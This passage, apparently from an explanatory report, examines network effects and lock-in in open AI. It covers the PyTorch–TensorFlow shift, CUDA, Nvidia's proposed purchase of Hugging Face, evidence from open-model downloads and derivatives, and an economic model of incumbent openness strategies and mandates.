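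- Shared skills. As more people learn a tool, it becomes easier to hire staff and find answers to questions. Knowledge of one library's commands mostly benefits that library. Knowing how to fine-tune or test a language model is useful with almost any model.
- Bug fixes. More users find more faults, and a repair to shared code reaches everyone who installs the next version. The gain goes first to one project, but rivals can copy the repair if the licence allows it. This channel works much better for code than for weights, which are harder to correct.
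- Add-ons. Popular tools attract more complements, as popular computers attracted more programs in 1985. An add-on that depends on the internal details of one model benefits that model alone. An add-on that works through a common interface benefits every model that uses the interface.
- Derivatives. A model that others have adapted to Thai, medicine or programming is useful to more people. The adapted weights belong to one family of models, so other families do not benefit directly. But a derivative can take users away from the original, and its makers can reuse their training data on a competing model.
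- Hardware support. Chip makers have more reason to speed up software that many people run. Models with a similar design can often share the improvement, so much of the gain goes to all of them.
- Common formats. When developers store models in the same type of file, or accept requests in the same form, users can combine tools and change models easily. These gains go to all compatible products. *Path Dependence*, an article on EH.net, gives a similar example from the railways, where a track gauge becomes more valuable to each railway as more connecting railways use it.

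An algorithm locks in its users less than a library or a model does. Anyone can implement a published method in a competing library, so its popularity mainly benefits the method itself, whichever library people run it in. Its inventors may get citations and job offers, but they have no product that users would find hard to leave.

Bug fixes only partly count as a network effect. If everyone else left, the remaining user would keep existing fixes and lose only future ones. Any derivative the user had already downloaded would also keep working.

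Common formats affect several of the other channels because they let skills, add-ons and hardware improvements carry over from one product to another. They make the whole network more useful and each product easier to leave. A developer that wants to keep the benefit therefore has a reason to encourage work that depends on its own weights or commands, while its users are better off with work they can take elsewhere.

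## How did open machine-learning libraries become common standards?

Researchers have shared machine-learning libraries for more than twenty years, so these libraries are a good place to look for network effects in open AI. Google released TensorFlow in 2015, and it quickly became the most popular library for training neural networks. Facebook (now Meta) later released PyTorch, and in 2019 more papers at the main research conferences used PyTorch than TensorFlow. Both libraries were free and open, so neither price nor access explains the change.

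### From Torch to PyTorch

Researchers at the Idiap institute in Switzerland released Torch, one of the earliest general machine-learning libraries, in 2002. Its later versions used Lua, a programming language that few scientists knew. In 2007, a group at the University of Montreal began Theano, which used Python, a far more popular language. Training a neural network requires working out how a small change to each weight would affect the network's errors. Theano did this automatically, which saved its users a lot of calculus and prevented many mistakes.

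Also in 2007, a student began scikit-learn as a summer project. The French public research institute Inria later led the project and published the first release in 2010. The library collects older methods, such as decision trees and linear regression, under one set of commands, so a program that uses one method needs only a small change to try another. It is still the usual choice for these methods, although no company owns it. The fourth study in Osborne's thesis is about how public and private money sustain it.

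TensorFlow had a much richer sponsor in Google, whose Brain research team began the work in 2011 for the company's own research and products. After the public release, Google's Jeff Dean said he hoped outsiders would adopt TensorFlow as a way of expressing many kinds of algorithm and help improve it. *Characterising Open Source Co-opetition in Company-hosted Open Source Software Projects* (2024), the study of competing companies in Osborne's thesis, quotes him.

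Facebook's researchers released PyTorch in 2016, which combined Torch's fast computing code with a Python interface. In September 2017 Theano's developers announced that they would stop major work on it because large companies now offered strong alternatives. This fits Katz and Shapiro's finding that sponsored technologies tend to beat unsponsored ones. Scikit-learn survived without a single corporate owner, but it had no comparable rival from Google or Facebook in its field.

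### How a library gathers users

Much of a library's growth comes from code that other people publish with it. A researcher who wants to improve on a published method usually starts from the existing code, and so needs the library it uses. The improved version uses the same library, and so does any later work that builds on it. Teachers choose the library their students will see in papers, and write tutorials for it. The students later bring it to their employers.

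Chip makers also favour popular libraries, because supporting one takes a lot of work. Someone has to write a fast routine for each operation, such as multiplying two large tables of numbers, and do it again for each type of chip. People who chose a less common library may have to wait for chip makers to support it.

Other developers then build more specialised libraries on top. In late 2018 Google published BERT, a language model that was the best yet at many tasks, with code for TensorFlow. Within weeks Hugging Face, then a small start-up with a chatbot app, had rewritten the code for PyTorch, so PyTorch users could use BERT without learning TensorFlow. Google could have prevented this only by keeping the model to itself. Hugging Face's code grew into Transformers, a library that lets people load and fine-tune thousands of models with a few standard commands.

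### Why TensorFlow's lead did not hold

For *The State of Machine Learning Frameworks in 2019*, an article in The Gradient, Horace He counted the papers that used PyTorch and TensorFlow at the main conferences. He was a Cornell student who later worked on PyTorch at Meta. At CVPR, the leading computer vision conference, 82 papers used PyTorch and 116 used TensorFlow in 2018. In 2019, 280 used PyTorch and 125 used TensorFlow, so PyTorch's share of the combined total rose from 41% to 69% in one year. At two of the main language conferences, its share was above 75%.

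Ease of use is the usual explanation, and it has a lot of merit. In the original TensorFlow, a programmer first described the whole calculation and then ran it. Mistakes often appeared only when the calculation ran, far from the line that caused them, and Python's ordinary debugging tools were of little help. PyTorch ran each line as it reached it, like any other Python program. That matters a great deal in research, where people change their programs every day.

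In 2015, before PyTorch came out, the Japanese company Preferred Networks released Chainer, which also ran each line of code immediately. Chainer never had anything like PyTorch's following, and in December 2019 the company gave it up and moved its own research to PyTorch. So ease of use was probably necessary but not enough to make a library a standard. PyTorch also had Facebook's engineers, the existing users of Torch, and a large English-speaking research community nearby.

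The field was also growing fast. Horace He's figures for CVPR show slightly more TensorFlow papers in 2019 than in 2018, so PyTorch could overtake TensorFlow by attracting most of the newcomers, who had no old code to rewrite, without winning over TensorFlow's existing users. An installed base protects a product much less when the number of users doubles every couple of years.

Switching was fairly easy for the researchers who did it. A research project may last only a few months, and the next one can start in a different library. Groups could also switch one at a time. In the simple model of lock-in, a better tool must pass a threshold share of the whole market, but a researcher cares mostly about what collaborators and close competitors use. If a laboratory of ten people agreed to switch, its members kept most of the benefits of a shared tool, even while everyone else used a different one.

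Companies moved to PyTorch more slowly than researchers did. TensorFlow had better tools for running finished models on servers and phones, and a firm with a working product had a lot to lose by rewriting it. Horace He found 1,541 recent job advertisements that mentioned TensorFlow and 1,437 that mentioned PyTorch, when PyTorch was already well ahead in research.

Google responded with TensorFlow 2 in September 2019, which ran each line of code immediately by default. This removed much of PyTorch's advantage, but researchers did not come back. Horace He had expected this, because most published code was now in PyTorch, authors who wanted readers would keep publishing in it, and collaborators would prefer it. PyTorch's lead kept growing even though the difference in quality had narrowed, which is the best evidence here for a network effect, but it is not conclusive. Many people still found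 TensorFlow 2 confusing, and Google had begun to divide its efforts by developing another library, JAX, which many of its own researchers preferred. TensorFlow 2 also required changes to old programs, so existing users had to rewrite some code whether they stayed or left.

The episode suggests that lock-in to an open library is real but fairly weak. TensorFlow's lead in research lasted about four years, and openness helped to shorten it, since PyTorch's developers could reuse Torch and anyone could convert a model that Google had published. The network effect then favored PyTorch. In late 2025 Hugging Face announced that the next version of Transformers would support only PyTorch. People who still depended on TensorFlow could keep using the old version or maintain it themselves, but it would no longer get new models.

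### Why Meta gave PyTorch to a foundation

By 2022 many of Meta's competitors relied on PyTorch, although Meta owned the project and had the final say over its direction. *Characterising Open Source Co-opetition* found that the host company wrote about 80% of the company-authored changes to PyTorch, TensorFlow and Transformers. Outside firms had some reason to limit their contributions, because a sole owner can reject their work or change the licence once they depend on the product.

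In August 2023, HashiCorp moved Terraform, its popular tool for setting up cloud services, from an open-source licence to a more restrictive one. *The New Dynamics of Open Source* (2024) found that, of the people who made five or more changes to the code in the year before the move, only two worked outside HashiCorp, and neither contributed much. The number was still two in the year after. Terraform had many users, so wide adoption does not guarantee outside contributions.

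In September 2022 Meta donated PyTorch to a new PyTorch Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation. *Why Companies "Democratise" Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes the arrangement. The foundation manages the website, code repository and social media accounts, and pays for hosting and events. Its first governing board had members from AMD, Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Hugging Face, IBM, Intel, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, so Google helped to oversee the main rival to its own library. The donation did not in itself change who approved the code, because the project kept its existing technical governance. Many of the people who approved the code worked for Meta.

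Companies that make such donations hope to attract contributors, reduce development costs and influence industry standards. They give up control because other firms are more willing to invest in a project that a competitor cannot take back. Meta had a good deal to gain because it uses PyTorch throughout its business and, as Mark Zuckerberg has said publicly, benefits from the improvements that outsiders contribute.

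*Igniting Innovation* (2024), a Harvard Business School working paper by the economists Daniel Yue and Frank Nagle, examines what happened after Meta donated PyTorch. Meta's own contributions fell, and those of outside companies rose. The increase came mainly from chip makers, with little change among companies that use PyTorch to build applications. This difference makes sense because every PyTorch user is a possible customer for a chip that runs PyTorch well, while a company that builds applications gets the same improvements whether or not it contributes.

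### CUDA, the closed layer underneath

Nvidia is one of those chip makers, and it controls the software that PyTorch most often relies on. When a PyTorch program multiplies two tables of numbers on an Nvidia chip, PyTorch passes the job to routines that Nvidia wrote with CUDA, its system for programming its chips. Nvidia introduced CUDA in 2007 and lets people use it for free, but it is proprietary. Although anyone can change PyTorch, outsiders cannot read or alter the most important Nvidia routines, which do most of the arithmetic.

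A PyTorch program can run on chips from AMD or Google if someone has written the necessary routines, which in principle makes it easier to leave Nvidia. But researchers who need more speed often write their own routines directly in CUDA, and each of these has to be rewritten for another chip. An automatic converter would help, but Nvidia's licence forbids people to reverse-engineer the output of its tools in order to run it on other companies' chips. TensorFlow users who wanted to convert BERT faced no such restriction.

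*Nvidia is Building a Shield of Concentrated Power* (Kirkwood, 2025) reports that France's competition authority expressed concern in 2024 about the AI industry's dependence on CUDA. CUDA has kept its position far longer than TensorFlow did, though the comparison is rough. Changing libraries takes time, but leaving CUDA also requires buying different chips, and Nvidia's have often been the fastest available.

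The largest customers can afford to leave, at least in part, because they can pay engineers to write the missing routines. According to Shivam's *AI in 2026*, Google reported in November 2026 that nearly 100 customers were using its AI chips, and Microsoft's Maia 200 chip was running work for its Copilot assistant by October. A university department usually cannot pay for that engineering, so it will use whatever already works.

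### Hugging Face and Nvidia's offer to buy it

Hugging Face became the usual place to publish models in much the same way that PyTorch became the usual library. Developers publish models there because people look for models there, and the large collection attracts more users. The Transformers library strengthens this effect by downloading models from Hugging Face's site by default. By September 2026, more than 18 million people used the site, which held over 3 million models and 500,000 data sets.

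On 3 September 2026 Nvidia announced that it had agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. That was about 86 times Hugging Face's annualised revenue of roughly $150 million, and Estrada (2026) concluded in Fortune that Nvidia was paying more for the company's position at the centre of open-source AI than for its present business. The price is about $720 for each person who uses the site. Most of them pay nothing, so the price is also an estimate of what their presence could be worth to a company that sells something else. Nvidia's main product is chips, and The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang’s return to Nvidia brings open-weight AI debate to forefront* points out that open-weight models widen the demand for chips beyond a handful of leading AI developers.

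Nvidia's chief executive, Huang (2026), promised in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* that the site would remain open to models from every developer and would continue to support competing chips and cloud services. He also promised that nobody would need Nvidia's hardware to build on the site or run models through it.

These promises rule out the most obvious abuses but leave room for milder ones. The Indian Express' *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion* (2026) reports that commenters on social media worry Nvidia could make models on the site run fastest on its own chips. Other chip makers would be in an awkward position, since they use Hugging Face to test and distribute their work. SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia confirms $12.9B acquisition of AI hosting platform Hugging Face* (2026) reports that AMD, Intel and Qualcomm invested in Hugging Face's most recent funding round, so they will at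 least get some of the money from the sale.

The US Justice Department has asked whether buying Hugging Face would let Nvidia capture a fundamental distribution point for AI, according to two people Reuters quoted in NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*. Such questions are routine for proposed mergers and are not evidence of wrongdoing. But *What are the various US federal and state probes faced by Nvidia* (2026) recounts that department officials have also explored whether Nvidia offered larger allocations of chips to customers who bought its other products. If it did, that would be a reason to doubt that it would keep Hugging Face neutral.

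The purchase was still awaiting regulatory clearance in early December 2026, and both companies expected to complete it in the first half of 2027. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026) reports that Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said upheaval at Nvidia had not derailed the plan. Huang, who had made the promises that Nvidia would have to keep, had left his post on 12 November over a matter unrelated to the purchase and returned on 1 December.

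Users could leave Hugging Face if Nvidia broke its word. Most of the models there are files that anyone may copy to another site, and Alibaba already runs a similar site, ModelScope. Copying the files would be easy, but a developer who moved alone would lose most of the audience, and many existing programs would still request their models from Hugging Face.

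## Do open-weight models show network effects in practice?

TensorFlow led machine-learning research for about four years before PyTorch overtook it. Leads among open-weight models have been shorter. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 language models released since ChatGPT and recorded which ones other developers used to make derivatives. Mistral's share of new derivatives peaked at 57% in December 2023. Meta led in the second half of 2024, peaking at 44% in August, but fell to 11% by February 2026. Alibaba's Qwen rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026.

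Qwen's rise could be a network effect, where each new derivative makes the family more attractive to the next developer. But Mistral's and Meta's models had also been popular, and their popularity did not last long. Developers may simply have moved to whichever open model was best at the time.

### What the figures count

Lambert and Brand count a download whenever a person or program requests a model's files from Hugging Face. This is a rough measure of use. A company can download a model once and copy it to a thousand servers, and this counts as one download, while an automated test may download the same small model many times a day. Models with fewer than 10 billion weights make up about 75% of the downloads. The count excludes downloads from other sites, such as Alibaba's ModelScope.

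Lambert and Brand removed unusual spikes from the download records up to 10 July 2025, but from August they added new downloads without this filter. Qwen overtook Llama in total downloads that September, and by March 2026 it had 942.1 million to Llama's 476 million. Some of this growth may be automated traffic that the filter would have caught, but that is unlikely to explain all of it, because Qwen's share of derivatives rose too.

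Lambert and Brand counted derivatives using a tag that uploaders can add to name the model they started from. They included a derivative if its parent was on their list and it had more than five downloads, and left out copies that only change the file format. This method misses untagged models and everything that companies keep private, and some spam got through in June 2024. Derivatives are still the better evidence here, because making one takes a decision and some work, and because an indirect network effect depends on this kind of complement.

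Longpre and colleagues studied a much broader market, using data on 851,000 Hugging Face models, including those for images, speech and search, and 2.2 billion downloads between June 2020 and August 2025. They counted at most one download of a model per user per day. For most comparisons, they ignored downloads of models more than a year old, because outdated software keeps requesting them. For example, vLLM, a program for running language models, automatically downloads an old Meta model during testing, though hardly anyone uses that model for anything else.

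In a report on open models published on 14 August 2026, Hugging Face counted 2.045 billion downloads of Qwen models so far that year and 151,448 derivatives, according to The Next Web's *Qwen is the world’s most downloaded open model, by a smaller margin*. Qwen had 2.6 times as many derivatives as Meta's models combined and 4.7 times as many as Llama alone, according to a passage quoted by Constellation Research. Google came second with 82,506 derivatives.

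Alibaba claims that Qwen had over 3 billion downloads in six months and more than 300,000 derivatives, about twice Hugging Face's count (Fortune, 2026). The most likely reason for the gap is that Alibaba included models published elsewhere. Hugging Face counts only what is on its own site, and The Next Web notes that Alibaba also distributes models through ModelScope. The two companies may also define a derivative differently. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a summary of the report, lists 28,531 conversions of Qwen models to GGUF, a file format popular for running models on home computers. Including such conversions makes a count much higher. Without a breakdown from Alibaba, nobody can say how much of the gap each reason explains.

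| Count | Models and period | Qwen's downloads | Qwen's derivatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lambert and Brand | About 1,500 language models, November 2023 to March 2026 | 942.1 million | 69% of new ones in February 2026 |
| Longpre and colleagues | All kinds of model released in the year to August 2025 | 4.6% of the total | Not counted separately |
| Hugging Face, in The Next Web | Models on its own site, 2026 up to the August report | 2,045 million | 151,448 in all |
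| Alibaba, in Fortune | Alibaba's own figures, six months to August 2026 | Over 3 billion | Over 300,000 in all |

The 4.6% is low partly because Longpre and colleagues included so many other kinds of model. They also credited each download to whoever uploaded the file, so a converted copy of a Qwen model counts for the person who converted it. Qwen is therefore clearly the most popular family of open language models, but it does not dominate open AI as a whole.

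### Concentration and old models

Longpre and colleagues found that concentration among developers fell for several years and began to rise again in 2025. If popularity protected the leaders, the same few developers should have stayed on top. The study measured concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of all market shares, so a monopoly scores 1 and ten equal competitors score 0.1.

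Before late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI together had 40% to 60% of downloads. The release of Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image generator, then drew in thousands of hobbyists who adapted it to different artistic styles. Developers outside the top twenty went from about 20% of downloads to more than 50%. In 2025 downloads concentrated again, this time around DeepSeek and Qwen, which together had 14% of recent downloads. Longpre and colleagues suggest that the market moves in cycles, in which a new technology scatters users, who then gather around new leaders.

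Their one-year limit removes automated requests, but it also removes anyone who deliberately stays with an old model, which a network effect would encourage. Hugging Face's 2026 figures have no such limit and look very different. According to The AI Wire, none of the 25 most downloaded models came out in 2026, and thirteen dated from 2022. One of the older models, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, had 1.55 billion downloads in seven months. This small model turns text into lists of numbers so that a program can search by meaning.

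Companies that keep using an old search model probably have reasons that have little to do with its other users. A company that changes its model has to process all its stored documents again, because the lists of numbers that the old and new models produce from them are not comparable. It would have to do the same work if it were the model's only user. This switching cost can keep an old model in use for years without any network effect.

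### Popularity or quality?

A market share of 69% does not by itself show that popularity attracts users. Lambert and Brand's simpler explanation is that people choose the best open model by default, so a small lead in performance can become a large lead in adoption. The best Chinese open model overtook the best American one in December 2024 on Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers without knowing which model wrote which. Chinese models passed American ones in total downloads the following summer. Those totals go back to 2023, so Chinese models would have taken time to catch up even if network effects had not kept users on American ones.

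If network effects are at work, a new model from a popular family should do better than its quality alone would justify, because it inherits the family's users and tools. Llama 4 is a good test because Meta released it in April 2025, just after Llama had reached its highest lead in total downloads. The new models did nothing to stop the move to Qwen, whose own new generation came out the same month. One complication is that the smallest Llama 4 model had 109 billion weights, too many for most people who had been fine-tuning the 8-billion version of Llama 3. They had no obvious successor, whereas Qwen released models in almost every size.

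Newcomers have also done well without an existing base of derivatives. Lambert and Brand compared each new model's downloads with those of the tenth most popular model in its size class at the same age. OpenAI's larger gpt-oss model had 19 times as many after a week and 20 times as many after six months, though OpenAI was already famous, unlike most newcomers. DeepSeek's models, by contrast, account for 47% of downloads in the largest size class, yet its V3.2 model stayed below that benchmark for as long as Lambert and Brand followed it.

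If network effects are at work, growth should also feed on itself. theCUBE Research's *State of Open Models in 2026*, an analyst's opinion piece, describes a "compounding cycle" in which Qwen's developers produce fine-tunes and tools that make the models easier to use, which attracts more developers. The numbers do not show much compounding. In the passage quoted by Constellation Research, Hugging Face reports roughly 180 to 210 new Qwen derivatives a day throughout the first seven months of 2026. These added about 40,000 derivatives, increasing the total by more than a third, but the daily rate stayed about the same. Hugging Face interprets the steady pace as a sign that developers use Qwen routinely, not just when a new version comes out. This is a fair reading, but developers can use a model routinely because it suits them, whatever others do.

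Qwen's share of downloads also varies by model size. It has 44% of downloads among models with fewer than 10 billion weights, while DeepSeek leads among the largest. This pattern fits the range of models in each family better than it fits the family's overall popularity. Qwen offers many small models, and DeepSeek concentrates on a few large ones. If overall popularity mattered most, Qwen should lead in every size class. But a derivative of a small model doesn't much help someone running a very large one, so each size class could still have its own network effects.

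The best evidence for a network effect is that Llama kept about 10% of new derivatives from May 2025 to March 2026, although Meta released few models in that time. These derivatives were new projects, so they are harder to dismiss as old programs repeating the same request. Google's Gemma kept a similar share.

Llama did much worse where changing models was easy. OpenRouter gives customers access to models from many companies, and they can switch by changing the model's name in their code. In January 2025, Llama models handled 37.4% of the text processed by the leading open models on OpenRouter. By August, Meta's share was zero because no Llama model was still among the ten most used. Someone who fine-tunes Llama may have training scripts that work with it, tutorials, and earlier results to compare with, but an OpenRouter customer needs none of these.

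One would expect this contrast if complements help keep developers with a model family, but there are other explanations. OpenRouter's customers may want large, capable models, while people who fine-tune on their own machines want small ones, and Llama's small models may have stayed competitive for longer. Some organisations may also avoid Chinese models whatever their quality.

Download totals depend too much on the counting method to settle whether Llama lasted. Praas, Balland and Ríos (2025) report that Llama 3.1 and 3.2, both from 2024, had more than 500 million downloads in 2025, which seems to support the idea that it did. But Lambert and Brand count fewer downloads for all Llama models up to March 2026. Meta has also started releasing open models again, launching Muse Glimmer in August 2026 (Ars Technica, *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot*, 2026), so later figures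 for Meta will combine existing loyalty with interest in its new models.

A better test would compare two models of similar quality, size, price and licence, one with many derivatives and one with few. Another would follow an event that changed the number of add-ons but not the model itself. The studies by Lambert and Brand and by Longpre and colleagues were designed to measure adoption, and neither attempts these tests. On present evidence, any network effect specific to one model family is weak compared with the differences in quality between model generations. In the earlier example of tools A and B, users stayed with the worse tool only if the benefit of its network outweighed the gap in quality. New open models reopen that gap every few months.

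Lambert expects Qwen's lead to last, writing in Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* that its advantage "will take year(s) to unwind". Qwen has more derivatives and a wider range of sizes than Llama had at its peak. But Llama's share of new derivatives fell by three-quarters in eighteen months, so he would need a reason to think that Qwen's users are less likely to switch.

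### Tools that work with any model

Much of the work that makes an open model useful carries over to its competitors. For example, the forum r/LocalLLaMA took its name from Meta's model, but its members now discuss all kinds of open-weight models.

Lee and colleagues studied how these members build on one another's work. One member released WizardVicunaLM, a fine-tuned model, along with a new training method, but could not afford to train larger versions. Others donated computing power to train it in three sizes, then shared compressed copies that needed less memory. Each user benefited from other users' interest in the model, which is an indirect network effect on a small scale. The training method could outlast the model because people could apply it to others.

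The most durable contributions were tools that worked with many models, such as llama.cpp, a program that runs language models on ordinary computers. Early updates to such programs often stopped older model files from working, so members pressed for everyone to adopt GGUF as a stable format. Lee and colleagues cite an earlier study in which Madiha Choksi and colleagues called users "nomadic" because they move to a newer model as soon as it beats the old one. Common tools make that easy, since someone who has a program that reads GGUF can usually try a new model by downloading another file.

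Volunteers make most of the converted versions of open-weight models. According to The AI Wire, Alibaba's Qwen team published only 54 of the 28,531 GGUF versions of its models. Three groups that repackage other people's models accounted for more than 22% of the recent downloads that Longpre and colleagues studied. One of them, lmstudio-community, had 16.4%, more than DeepSeek and Qwen combined under their own names. A developer whose model runs in the common formats can reach these groups' users immediately, even without an established model family.

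As open models gain users, the tools for them improve, and nearly every open model benefits. The network effect is therefore stronger for open models as a group than for any one of them. This helps users but gives the developer of the leading model little advantage over rivals.

theCUBE Research warns that lock-in can move down to file formats, programs for running models and software for particular chips. CUDA shows that this can happen, but the risk is smaller when the tool itself is open. When some members of r/LocalLLaMA grew tired of changes to llama.cpp, one of them copied its code and started a more stable version called KoboldCpp. Both programs could then develop separately, and users could choose between them.

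### Why people choose open models, and why many firms do not

The main reason people on r/LocalLLaMA give for using open models is control, not popularity. Lee and colleagues analysed 134 heavily discussed posts from March 2023 to January 2025, along with some of their comments. One member complained that unannounced changes to a company's model had broken their work, which cannot happen with a model stored on one's own computer. Another used a model in therapy and needed to keep patients' information private. Many disliked the safety filters on closed models and wanted versions that would write horror or erotic fiction.

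Members also liked being able to experiment without paying for each request. One calculated that processing 8 billion tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) cost $20 in electricity at home, compared with $400 from the cheapest online service. Another found that a computer with Apple's M4 chip would have to run at full capacity for six years before it worked out cheaper than using OpenAI's models. Both could be right, because only the second calculation includes the price of the hardware.

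These enthusiasts are probably more willing than most people to put up with difficult software, but even they complained about confusing installation steps and scattered projects. They found that open models could do well on narrow tasks but generally lagged behind closed ones, especially in languages other than English. Their complaints about quality may be out of date, because the posts end just as DeepSeek's R1 appeared and open models have improved a great deal since then.

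Businesses use open models less than their low prices would suggest. Longpre and colleagues cite findings by the economists Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue that closed models had 80% of usage and 95% of revenue, although open models cost about a sixth as much to deploy. These shares imply that customers paid nearly five times as much per unit of use for closed models.

Some of these customers may be wasting money, but a lower price does not make an open model the better purchase. Running one privately means buying or renting hardware and paying people to maintain it. A firm can avoid this by using a company that hosts open models, so hardware costs cannot fully explain why customers choose closed ones. In some jobs, a slightly more reliable model is worth a much higher fee, such as when a mistake in a legal document would cost thousands of dollars. A firm that already uses a closed model would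 also have to rewrite its instructions and repeat its tests before switching, and it might not trust an unfamiliar supplier.

Companies building closed models also have an advantage in usage data. A member of r/LocalLLaMA pointed out that OpenAI learns what people want from a huge number of ChatGPT conversations, and that companies building open models have nothing comparable.

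## When does it pay a developer to open a model?

Qwen's popularity does not cover Alibaba's training costs, since competing companies can host the models and keep the fees. A developer that needs revenue has to gain from openness in some other way, perhaps by selling a related service or by keeping customers who have grown used to its models. Several economists have tried to work out when such gains are large enough to justify openness.

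### An incumbent, an entrant and one customer

In *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025), Xu, Wang and colleagues imagine an established developer, the incumbent, which expects a competitor to arrive soon. Its customer is a deployer, meaning a firm that adapts a general-purpose model and offers the result to the public as an application. In the version of November 2026, events happen in this order:

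1. The incumbent sets a fee for each unit of use, which can be high or low, and decides how open to make its model.
2. The deployer decides how much work to put into adapting the model, and people use the application more if it is better.
3. An entrant offers a model of equal basic ability at the low fee.
4. The deployer chooses between the two models and adapts the one it prefers, and people use the application again.

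Openness here means anything public that makes a model cheaper to adapt, including documentation, tools and legal permissions as well as weights. So a developer can be very open and still charge for running the model. But Xu and colleagues leave out both deployers that run downloaded weights on their own machines and other companies that host the incumbent's model. Both would weaken the incumbent's power to charge.

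Let *Q* be the quality of the application. In the model, *Q* also measures the deployer's effort and how much people use the application. In the first period the deployer earns (*θ* − *w*)*Q*, where *θ* is its revenue per unit of use and *w* is the fee. Adapting the model costs it *cQ*²/(1 + *η*), where *η* is the model's openness and *c* sets the general level of costs. Each improvement costs more than the last, so the deployer stops at

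*Q*₁ = (1 + *η*)(*θ* − *w*)/2*c*.

A lower fee or a more open model leads the deployer to do more work, which results in a better application and more use.

In the second period, the deployer either stays with the incumbent or switches to the entrant. If it stays, its experience lowers its costs by a factor of 1 + *kQ*₁, where *k*, the strength of learning, is how much each unit of past use helps with the same developer's next model. If it switches, that experience is worthless, but the material the incumbent published also helps with the entrant's model and lowers costs by a factor of 1 + *η*. Both developers charge the low fee and open their models fully, since they have no later competitor to worry about. The deployer therefore stays if *kQ*₁ is at least *η*.

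Alibaba and DeepSeek illustrate the second force. DeepSeek built one of its R1 models on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B, and the same fine-tuning software works with both. A firm that had learned to adapt the Qwen model could keep much of its software if it switched to DeepSeek's, although it would have to repeat the training and testing.

The deployer's experience in this model is a switching cost, not a network effect, because there is only one deployer and it gains nothing from anyone else's choice. But the incumbent has the same problem as the owner of a popular tool who makes it compatible with others, because whatever makes its product easier to use also makes it easier to leave.

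### Harvest, Defend and Dominate

As long as openness does not change which model the deployer picks later, more of it means more use and more fees. The incumbent should therefore either open its model fully and accept that the deployer will leave, or open it as far as it can without losing the deployer. Xu and colleagues show that this leaves three strategies worth considering:

- Harvest: charge the high fee, open the model fully, and let the deployer go in the second period.
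- Defend: charge the high fee, but publish little enough that the deployer stays.
- Dominate: charge the low fee, so that the deployer uses the model heavily and gains a lot of experience with it. The incumbent can then publish more than under Defend and still keep the deployer.

The table applies the paper's equations to values from its illustrations: revenue of 5 per unit of use, fees of 2.5 and 0.5, a cost level of 1 and a maximum openness of 1.5. Welfare is the sum of all three firms' profits and the benefit to the application's users.

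| Strength of learning (*k*) | Incumbent's strategy | First fee | Openness | Quality, period 1 | Quality, period 2 | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Harvest | 2.5 | 1.50 | 3.1 | 14.1 | 154 |
| 0.20 | Defend | 2.5 | 0.33 | 1.7 | 7.5 | 56 |
| 0.26 | Dominate | 0.5 | 1.41 | 5.4 | 13.6 | 159 |
| 0.26, full openness required | Harvest | 2.5 | 1.50 | 3.1 | 14.1 | 154 |

Openness falls and then rises as learning (*k*) gets stronger. When *k* is small, the deployer learns so little that the incumbent could keep it as a customer only by publishing almost nothing, which would sacrifice too much use. At a *k* of about 0.19, keeping the deployer becomes worthwhile, and openness drops abruptly from 1.5 to about 0.32. It then rises slowly to 0.42, because stronger learning lets the incumbent publish more without losing the deployer. When *k* reaches about 0.24, the incumbent cuts its fee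 to build up the deployer's experience faster, and openness jumps to 1.14.

The incumbent's interests and everyone else's can diverge sharply. When *k* is 0.2, choosing Defend over Harvest raises the incumbent's profit by only about 1%, from 7.8 to 7.9, but cuts total welfare by almost two-thirds.

Nobody has measured *k* for a real application. Xu and colleagues propose an experiment in which similar teams would get different amounts of practice with one model, then adapt both that model and a competitor's to the same standard. The savings on the familiar model would show how much the teams had learned, and the savings on the competitor's would show how much of that learning they could apply to another model.

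### How a duty to be open can backfire

If a government requires full openness, an incumbent that would have chosen Harvest changes nothing. One that would have chosen Defend has to publish more at the same fee, which always raises welfare in the model.

The problem arises with Dominate, where the incumbent was charging little because it expected to keep the deployer. Full openness makes keeping the deployer impossible, so the incumbent raises its first fee from 0.5 to 2.5 (last row of the table). The deployer then does much less work in the first period, even though the model is easier to adapt. In the second period it does slightly more, because it can adapt the entrant's model more easily. Total welfare falls by about 3%. Xu and colleagues call this an openness trap.

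Their own numbers make the trap look like a rare exception. With the values in the table, it occurs only when *k* is between about 0.257 and 0.267, the top of the range they study. Above 0.267, an incumbent charging the low fee could keep the deployer even with a fully open model. When *k* is 0.2, the same requirement would multiply welfare by 2.7. Different values in the table would change these results, but the model is better evidence that a mandate can do harm than that it usually does.

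The trap also disappears under several plausible changes to the assumptions:

- The deployer can use some of its experience with the entrant's model. With the same values, the trap vanishes once the learning coefficient for the entrant's model exceeds about 0.005, compared with about 0.26 for the incumbent's.
- Published material helps less with competing models. The trap vanishes if this benefit is two-thirds of its original strength or less, although some incumbents will still restrict openness.
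- Each unit of use carries an extra cost, such as computing. In an example with a slightly lower high fee, a cost of 0.25 per unit was enough to turn the loss at a *k* of 0.26 into a gain.
- The entrant has to pay to enter the market. At intermediate entry costs, the incumbent may limit openness to keep the entrant out altogether, and with the values in the table a mandate that lets the entrant in raises welfare. But low entry costs can make the trap more likely, because the mandate then leads someone to pay a cost that the market would otherwise have avoided.

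The first of these changes seems the most realistic, because many skills and tools carry over from one language model to another. A deployer whose product depends on one model's quirks would fit the original assumptions better.

Current laws are also much milder than the requirement in the model. The EU's AI Act, for example, makes developers give technical documents to regulators and to firms that build on their models, but the public gets only a summary of the training data. Competitors don't necessarily benefit from documents that only a regulator sees.

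Subsidies can backfire in a similar way. If a government pays part of the deployer's bill, an incumbent that would have chosen Dominate may switch to Defend. It then raises its fee by more than the subsidy and publishes less, so the deployer pays more for a model that is harder to adapt.

### Developers that own applications

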